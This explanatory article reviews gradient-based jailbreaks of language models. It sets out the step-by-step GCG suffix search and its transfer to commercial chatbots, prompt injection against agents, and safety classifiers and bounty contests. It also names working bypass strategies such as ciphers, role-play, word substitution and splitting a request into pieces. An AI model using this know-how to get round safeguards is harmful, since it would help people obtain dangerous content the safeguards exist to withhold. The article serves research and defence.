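# Did gradient-based jailbreaks of LLMs make adversarial attacks practical again?

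## What is a gradient-based jailbreak, and why was it a surprise?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it up to refuse. Until 2023, people wrote nearly all jailbreaks by hand, typically by giving a chatbot a role to play or a cover story for the request. To create a gradient-based jailbreak, a program uses a model's internal numbers to search for a string of text, mostly nonsense to a human reader, that makes the model comply. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

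Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and a chatbot builds its reply by choosing one token at a time. Kolter (2023), a co-author of GCG, explained how these models learn to refuse harmful requests in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Developers first train the model on trillions of tokens of internet text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller collection that includes harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns from a few such examples to refuse harmful requests more generally. The harmful knowledge stays in the model, and Kolter said the developers have only "plastered over it".

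A gradient gives, for each number that goes into a calculation, the rate at which the result would change if that number rose slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce errors. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged, take the gradient with respect to the input, and nudge the input until the model makes a mistake. An input altered on purpose to make a machine learning model err is called an adversarial example.

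### Adversarial examples before 2023

Research on adversarial attacks developed mainly through work on images. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph that a classifier labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the pixels, the same classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini added that this is "not a real threat", since nobody has a use for making a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. The example mattered because it exposed a weakness that seemed to affect all of machine learning.

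Researchers spent a decade trying to repair that weakness and mostly failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, bypassed seven of the nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, eventually broke more than 50 published defences. In his talk, Carlini described a defence from a top security conference whose accuracy under attack fell to 5% after a one-character change to the evaluation code. He said progress was very limited after more than nine thousand papers, and *Position* (2025), by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, still described the image problem as largely unsolved.

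The flaw caused very little alarm in industry, even though nobody could fix it. The defences that partly worked were, according to Zou and colleagues, "almost never used in practice", because they required a lot of computation, made the model worse on ordinary inputs and stopped only a narrow class of attack. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

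This neglect did companies little harm because attackers had easier methods, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers on defences assumed that an attacker receives an ordinary image and may change it only slightly, ideally too slightly for a human to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to follow that rule and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers create their images from scratch. The literature's favourite scenario was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works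 in any light and from any angle.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. According to their slides, they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which had been unsure about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and when the researchers looked closely at a few of the rest, they found tricks that are decades old. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

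This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the claim in the paper's title. An incident database holds only what somebody noticed and reported. The phishing samples were pages the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page that gradients had pushed well past the detector. The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Still, nobody has produced an example of a real attacker using gradients in the fields the paper covered. As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a detection system. It attributes this to intruders having no access to the deployed model's gradients and usually being unable to query the system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*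 surveyed 271 practitioners and found more generally that the attacks academics study do apply to real systems, but that researchers tend to assume the attacker has information that real attackers seldom have.

Chatbots changed part of this picture. In a later account of their work, Zou and colleagues point out that few earlier models let the public type in whatever they liked, whereas millions of people now do so with models whose developers are trying to prevent certain answers. An attacker's message to a chatbot can also be complete gibberish, because no human checks it for tampering. The objection about invisible changes therefore no longer applies, but the one about easier means still does, because hand-written jailbreaks were already in wide circulation.

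### Why text resisted

Gradient attacks also did not work well on text. An attacker can create an adversarial image by making many slight changes to its pixels in the right directions, but text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. The attacker can instead adjust the numerical vectors into which the model converts its tokens, but the resulting vectors will almost never match real tokens, so they can't be turned back into text to type into the model.

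*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two of the existing attack methods, ARCA and GBDA. Each could control up to 30 tokens of a conversation, and an attack counted as a success if the reply contained a chosen piece of toxic text. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%. Taken at face value, these low rates suggested that safety training was working.

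The paper next tested whether the attacks themselves were weak. It used GPT-2, a small older model, and targets for which the researchers had already found a working input by brute force. A competent search should therefore succeed every time. ARCA succeeded in 11% of cases and GBDA in 3%, and with ten times as many tokens to change they reached only 31% and 10%. The failures on Vicuna were therefore better evidence that the attacks were weak than that Vicuna was robust. The researchers also attacked open models that accept images alongside text, and there the older methods of altering pixels succeeded in every case. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text would break text-only models too.

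GCG confirmed that conjecture about a month later, and Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both papers. Kolter was not surprised that GCG worked on open models, because an attacker who has all of a model's parameters should be able to break it. The first surprise was that GCG, which Kolter called close to the simplest thing one could do with gradients, worked where more elaborate methods had failed. The second was that its output also worked on models it had never been run on.

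### How GCG works

The attacker takes a request that the model refuses and, without changing its wording, appends an adversarial suffix. The suffix starts as a row of filler tokens, which the algorithm then replaces one at a time.

Each replacement should make a certain opening more likely: an affirmative phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Earlier work had found that a model which begins its reply this way usually carries on and delivers. The restatement matters. If the target were a bare "Sure", the search might settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and do something innocent, which would also get a "Sure". Zou and colleagues define the loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target. For an input x and a target with tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_H, it is

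L(x) = −ln p(t₁ | x) − ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − ln p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1}).

Each term is the loss on one target token, given that the model has already produced the target tokens before it. The attacker doesn't have to specify, or even know, the harmful answer.

A single step of the search then goes as follows.

1. **Gradient.** The model represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry of these lists. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 32,000, that makes 640,000 slopes, one for each possible single-token swap.
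2. **Shortlist.** At each position the algorithm keeps the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. **Exact check.** The slopes describe what a tiny change would do, and swapping a whole token is not a tiny change, so the promises are unreliable. The algorithm draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and runs the model on each to compute the true loss.
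4. **Greedy choice.** It adopts the swap with the lowest true loss and starts again from there.

Suppose, for example, that the target is the two-token phrase "Of course". The model gives "Of" a probability of 0.1 and, after "Of", gives "course" a probability of 0.5. The phrase therefore has probability 0.05, and the loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. If one swap in the suffix raises the probability of "Of" to 0.4 and leaves that of "course" unchanged, the phrase has probability 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.61. The gradient may have predicted a lower loss for another swap, but if the exact check shows that this swap only lowers the probability of "Of" to 0.08, its loss is 3.22 and the algorithm rejects it.

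To find a suffix that works on many requests, the algorithm sums the gradients and losses across the requests, adding a new request only once the current suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also sum losses across several models, which is simplest when the models share a vocabulary because their gradients then refer to the same tokens.

A typical run takes 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations for one request on one model. With 25 requests, the total can approach 6.4 million, since each candidate must be scored on every active request. That is a lot of computing, but far less than testing all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Apruzzese and colleagues had noted that researchers usually measure an attack's effort by the number of queries it sends to its target. The search sends none, because it runs entirely on the attacker's own machine.

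Very little of this was new. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) had used the same gradient shortlist and exact check to find trigger words that bring out what a language model already knows, rather than to attack it. With such words, one model judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. Zou and colleagues made a change they call "seemingly minor". AutoPrompt tries replacements at only one position in the prompt, chosen in advance, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once for the same number of evaluations.

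### White-box results

To see whether it was minor, Zou and colleagues tested GCG and three older methods on two small open chatbots, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients. In the main test, each method trained a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 100 others. They counted a reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. In a separate test, each method had to make the model output one exact harmful string, starting a new search for each string.

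| Method | Held-out requests, Vicuna-7B | Held-out requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 98% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| GCG | 98% | 84% | 88% | 57% |

On Vicuna, GCG and AutoPrompt did equally well on the held-out requests, so AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, would have been enough to break it. GCG did better on Llama-2, where it raised the success rate from 35% to 84%, and on the exact strings, which require much finer control over the output. Oddly, the shared suffix also worked better on Llama-2 than suffixes that GCG computed separately for each request, which succeeded only 56% of the time. This may be because a suffix that has to work for 25 requests cannot rely on quirks of any one of them.

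The method was within reach earlier, but nobody had used it to break chatbots. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* speculates that this was because researchers working on text had adopted the standards used for attacks on images. They were trying to fool classifiers with edits that preserved a sentence's meaning, and by that standard a nonsense string didn't count as a successful attack. Such strings became interesting only once models were capable enough to be worth jailbreaking.

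### Three tests of "practical"

Breaking a 7-billion-parameter model on one's own computer is still some way from a practical attack. Earlier criticisms of adversarial examples suggest what else a practical attack would require.

The attack has to work on a system the attacker cannot inspect, because commercial developers keep their weights private. Outsiders have only black-box access, which means they see just the replies. The GCG team had not planned to attack such systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the team was discussing its results on Meta's open model, and it worked. When an attack built on one model works against another, this is called transfer.

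It also has to get past the safeguards around dangerous capabilities. In Kolter's own demonstration, ChatGPT explained how to hot-wire a car. He conceded that this was "just not that big a deal", since anyone can look it up and the instructions may well have been wrong. An attack matters more if it obtains help that a search engine would not give, from a system whose developer has tried seriously to withhold it.

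A gradient-based jailbreak also has to beat writing one by hand, or attackers will do that instead. A result in the GCG paper hints that it might not. When the suffixes failed against GPT-3.5, one author spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of those requests then succeeded.

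## Did the attack transfer to commercial chatbots, and does it still?

The attack did transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023, although its success rate depended heavily on the chatbot and on how success was counted. In a June 2026 test, text computed on a small open model almost never worked on the much newer GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that test used a related kind of attack.

### The 2023 experiment

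Zou and colleagues computed three suffixes using the same 25 harmful requests. Two came from separate runs on two Vicuna models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They tested the suffixes on 388 new requests to five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
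|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, plus an instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
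| Ensemble: at least one suffix works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The single suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4. In the ensemble row, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked: the three originals or the long one made by joining them. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could achieve, since trying four strings takes almost no effort, but it overstates how well any one string transfers. The test was even looser for PaLM-2, because the researchers drew eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66.0% in the ensemble row is therefore the result of up to 32 tries per request.

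The baselines matter most for GPT-4, which complied with 8% of the requests without any attack and with 13.1% when the prompt specified how to begin the response. The single suffix roughly doubled the 13.1% rate. Joining the suffixes greatly raised compliance on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer input and replied with requests for clarification.

The paper's headline numbers are slightly inconsistent. The running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. The differences don't change the overall conclusion, and the table has the advantage of separating results for one suffix from results for several.

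The automated attack almost never worked on Claude 2. The paper does show a harmful reply from it, but the researchers first engaged the model in a simple, human-designed word game that substituted other words for key terms in the request.

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and they expected the suffixes in the paper to stop working. A company can easily block a known suffix, but an attacker can run the search again to find a different one, so the lasting question is whether new suffixes still transfer.

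### Was it because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT?

The newer models in the table resisted better, but Zou and colleagues warned against taking this as evidence that safety training was improving. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Earlier research on images had found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its imitator than between unrelated models. GPT-3.5 may therefore have looked weak, and Claude 2 strong, partly because the attackers developed their attacks on a rough copy of GPT-3.5.

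If this explanation is right, suffixes computed on an imitation of Claude should work better on Claude, and likewise for GPT-4. The researchers proposed that test but ran only a similar one, in which suffixes from models trained on Claude's output had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. We can't tell from that average whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

Distillation also can't fully explain the transfer. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked about as often on PaLM-2 as on GPT-3.5 (31.7% against 34.3%, though PaLM-2 was given eight tries), and optimizing on Guanaco as well raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be expected between any language models trained on similar sources.

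Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested both ideas on open models. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded, for every prompt, which 100 others the model represented most similarly. If G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbour links, the similarity is

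|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. Across all 380 ordered pairs of 20 models, no pair with high similarity showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

They then made models more alike by training a "student" from one family to imitate a "teacher" from another on 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student's safety training intact, they mixed in refusals the student had generated, and they never sent the teacher a harmful request. In the largest case, with Google's Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. GCG suffixes computed on the students after this training always transferred better to the teachers than suffixes computed on the same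 students before it.

This is good evidence for the distillation account. If the result carries over to commercial models, a developer could not rely on spotting harmful requests in its logs, because the attacker would practise on another model. But Angell and colleagues tested no commercial model, and they found that transfer improved, not that it was high, so it could still be low against a well-defended target.

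### The case against universal transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on a wider range of models. They computed three suffixes for each of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, which shows how much the outcome depends on luck. The earlier scoring counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even a rambling non-answer. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a separate model that judges whether a reply is harmful, and subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it.

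Six of their 13 open models (the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling models) had gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two replies is better. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco had no reliable effect on these six, and for three of them the average gain was exactly zero. Computing suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves didn't help. A suffix from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter one, and vice versa. Attacks often failed even on the model they were computed on. Three suffixes computed on the larger Llama-2 raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points.

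Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, using the older phrase check, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put less weight on both results because OpenAI could have patched its models or added filters without telling anyone. The GPT-3.5 result is hard to explain by preference training alone, since OpenAI had trained that model on human preferences too. The distillation account explains it better, because GPT-3.5 was the only preference-trained target for which the attackers had a model trained to imitate it.

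However, the same paper also has evidence against that account. Meade and colleagues trained their own imitation of the smaller Llama-2 on its replies. The copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, yet GCG broke it within a few steps. They tried to transfer suffixes from 21 sources, including this copy, and even those from the best source had almost no effect on the original Llama-2. Training a copy on a model's answers evidently doesn't guarantee that suffixes found on the copy will work on the model. Angell and colleagues' more positive finding may reflect weaker teachers, better imitation, or their decision to count only jailbreaks that were already strong on the student.

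Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, so a better search method might still do so.

### Attempts to restore transfer

A 2024 paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, showed how much the choice of suffix matters. The researchers computed 50 suffixes on Llama-2, each for a single request. The best one jailbroke Llama-2 on 92% of all the harmful requests, and a suffix from the same batch worked on 50% of requests to GPT-3.5. A test that averages three suffixes, as Meade and colleagues' did, will usually miss such outliers. But an attacker has to find out which of the 50 they are, and on a commercial system that means sending messages the company can see.

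The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewards a suffix for switching off the model's internal refusal mechanism, as well as for making an agreeable opening likely. This raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to over 56%. The new suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 on 86% of requests, to GPT-4 on 36% and to GPT-4o on 22%, so an improved attack could still transfer to GPT-4-class models in 2024.

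Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, blamed GCG's target phrase for poor transfer. A model may be willing to answer but would open in other words, and GCG then spends optimization steps forcing the exact wording, including formatting details that differ between models. Yang and colleagues told the model in the prompt how to begin and computed the loss on only the first few tokens of the target. For suffixes built on Llama-3-8B, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, as judged by a classifier on 200 requests.

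The results behind that average varied widely by model. Success reached almost 90% on Vicuna and Qwen2, while on GPT-4 it rose from 5.8% to 13.5%. In the paper's breakdown, adding only the written instruction gave an average of 44.8%, and using only the shortened loss gave 14.1%, which is lower than plain GCG. Most of the improvement therefore depended on combining a human-written sentence with the optimized text.

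Neither paper explains why one suffix works on many requests and another on few. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied 1,200 suffixes, each computed on Gemma-2 2B for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. A chatbot's input ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where its reply should start. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens, nearly every jailbreak failed. The harmful request normally has a large influence on the model's state at those tokens, but a successful suffix displaces that influence. The suffixes that displaced it most strongly worked on the most requests.

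"Universal" here means effective across requests to one model. Chatbots in general have such marker tokens, so the mechanism could also help explain transfer between models, but Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test that. They showed that weakening the effect inside the model at least halves the attack's success with little loss of usefulness, so developers could also use the finding for defense.

### The evidence from 2026

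*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) tests the most recent models in this literature. It studies prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. The researchers used simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems, and counted an attack as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the attacker's action, such as sending a particular email.

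The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to optimize 15 tokens before the hidden instruction and 15 after it. To measure transfer, they took 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal and kept only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. They then tried these, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model | Injection built for one task | Injection built for many tasks |
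|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Transfer seems to depend on how similar the target model is to the source, much as Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would suggest. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since the attack kept about half of its strength on a Qwen model nearly sixty times larger than the source but lost almost all of it on GPT-5-mini.

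It is uncertain how far this carries over to jailbreaks. An injection has to pull the agent away from its user's task and produce an exact action, which is harder than getting a chatbot to start answering. GPT-5 also often responded to injections with a clarifying question, which makes the injection fail because the attacker isn't there to reply. Someone attempting a jailbreak could answer the question. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model and acknowledge that optimizing on several, as Zou and colleagues did, might improve transfer.

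Their comparison of methods is even less favourable to gradients. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box method in which one language model writes candidate attacks, another scores the target's responses, and the search keeps and refines the best candidates. Across all 80 pairings on Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, using the versions of each built for many tasks. TAP was also faster, taking 2.4 hours per run against GCG's 21.9. But TAP used GPT-5 to write the attacks, and when GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, its success rate fell to 10.7%, below GCG's. With GPT-5 as the target, TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time.

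The researchers also replaced GCG's gradient with random choice and kept the rest of the search the same. On the two domains they checked, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. So for this task, the gradient added little or nothing, even on the model where the attacker had access to it.

*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026), by contrast, reports that text optimized with ordinary GCG on the old Llama-2-7B jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Flash on 44.8% of 200 requests, and that a broader search raised this to 56.7%. If those numbers are right, the attack still often transfers to a commercial model from 2025. But the prompt also includes a plain instruction on how to begin the reply, and the paper gives no result for that instruction without the optimized text, so readers can't tell how much the optimization contributed. The description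 of the set-up also names a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a note under one appendix table says that the table's standard deviations are placeholders still to be filled in.

The broadest recent claim comes from a CyberScoop podcast of the same month, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. Its summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The speaker is Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the GCG paper and now heads the security company Gray Swan AI. The summary gives no date, target or method for these jailbreaks, so it doesn't establish that they used gradients. Because Fredrikson co-wrote the GCG paper, he was most likely recounting the 2023 result, which fits the description exactly. The podcast is therefore weak evidence that such attacks work on the frontier systems of 2026,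 and the measurements on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 deserve more weight.

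## What have jailbreak bounties and the Fable 5 suspension shown?

Contests with cash prizes have shown that people can still jailbreak a well-defended chatbot, but in the one contest where somebody fully succeeded, it took 339 people about 3,700 hours. In June 2026, by contrast, a US government order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline over a bypass that was an ordinary request in plain English. Nothing in the contests or the suspension suggests that anyone used a gradient-based attack.

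### A second model that reads the conversation

GCG targets a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers now also use safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or replies and block those classified as harmful. A suffix that overcomes this training is no longer enough, because a classifier can still block the prompt or the reply.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules that allow, for example, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to generate many examples of allowed and prohibited prompts and replies. Anthropic translates some of these into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless queries written by a contractor, so that the classifiers learn to let those through. It then trains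 one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge replies. The second classifier checks a reply token by token and can stop it midway. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

To test the system, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, some designed to get around classifiers, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

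A success rate of 4.4% still leaves about 440 working prompts. Someone who tried 16 prompts drawn at random from the set would have about a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 0.51). The prompts were also fixed in advance, unlike the adaptive attacks that had broken most image defences. Anthropic therefore paid people to look for jailbreaks as well.

### Two contests, two results

The first contest was invitation-only and tested a prototype of the classifiers. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A filter that blocks nearly everything is easy to build, so this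 result is only weak evidence that a usable product would resist jailbreaks.

The second contest, from 3 to 10 February 2025, was open to the public and used a version that refused far less. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which helped run the contest, credits one team with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. To pass the last question, the team with the borderline jailbreak had to type parts of the answer into the prompt. The other two entrants used different jailbreaks for different levels. The four shared $55,000.

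Anthropic pointed out two features that made the public contest easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week and doesn't have to report a success.

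According to Anthropic, the most successful strategies were ciphers and encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. People can write all of these by hand, unlike the strings that GCG computes. Some winners may have used software to refine their prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say. Participants probably didn't use gradients directly, because they had no access to the weights of Claude or of the classifiers. They could have tried suffixes computed on open models, but Anthropic doesn't list these among the strategies that worked.

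### Should a partial jailbreak count?

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed that the invited contest counted only universal jailbreaks. He argued that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The public contest gives his objection some support, because partial success was evidently common there. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also the total number of participants, probably because Anthropic counted only people who got that far.

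Anthropic set its stricter bar because universal jailbreaks "pose the greatest risk of enabling real-world harm", according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone who needs a new jailbreak for each one will take longer and set off more alarms. This argument is good for a beginner who needs help throughout, but weaker for an expert who lacks a single step. Two of the four winners also got through all eight questions without a universal jailbreak.

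The same post describes what Anthropic changed after further attacks on the first system. Some attackers had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, for example across the functions of a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, such as by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that sees only the reply may miss that, so the new one reads the prompt and reply together. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but took 50% more computing power. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations Claude already computes while writing its reply. Only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe go on to the classifier that reads both prompt and reply.

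The complete system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output. That is plausible when attackers lack access to the model's internals, but *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* had already optimized suffixes against an internal refusal mechanism in open models. The advantage therefore probably depends on keeping the weights secret.

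Some of these jailbreaks also made Claude's answers less accurate, lowering its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. A contest that checks only whether the model answered in detail can therefore overstate what an attacker gains.

### Bounties and public tests in 2026

Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than the bugs that traditional software bounties cover. A software bug is usually a mistake in a particular piece of code that a programmer can correct. A jailbreak exploits the way a model generalizes from its training, so blocking one prompt may leave many variations open. Jailbreaks are also harder to report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Anthropic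 opened one such channel in mid-2026, a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model.

Gray Swan, the company that Fredrikson heads, runs public red-teaming competitions in its Arena and reuses the attacks to test new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which draws on 19 Arena challenges, reports how often a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once, and the rates don't show whether any one technique works across many requests.

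FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Gleave runs, tried to estimate the cost of finding such a technique. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast with Gleave, gives the number of combinations as roughly 1,500. Some were random, and an expert weighted others towards techniques likely to work. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. They then calculated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

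| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every domain; $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Breaking the most expensive models thus costs at least 240 times as much as breaking the cheapest. This gap is the most useful finding, because all four models faced the same attacks. FAR.AI's bar for "universal" was also lower than Anthropic's, which makes it more impressive that the search found no universal jailbreaks for two of the models. But the $14,000 is an estimate based on that failed search, and it applies only to this way of searching. Gleave said that the test was deliberately easier than it could have been, since it left out attackers who study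 each refusal and adjust. For some models, using an expert's judgement increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

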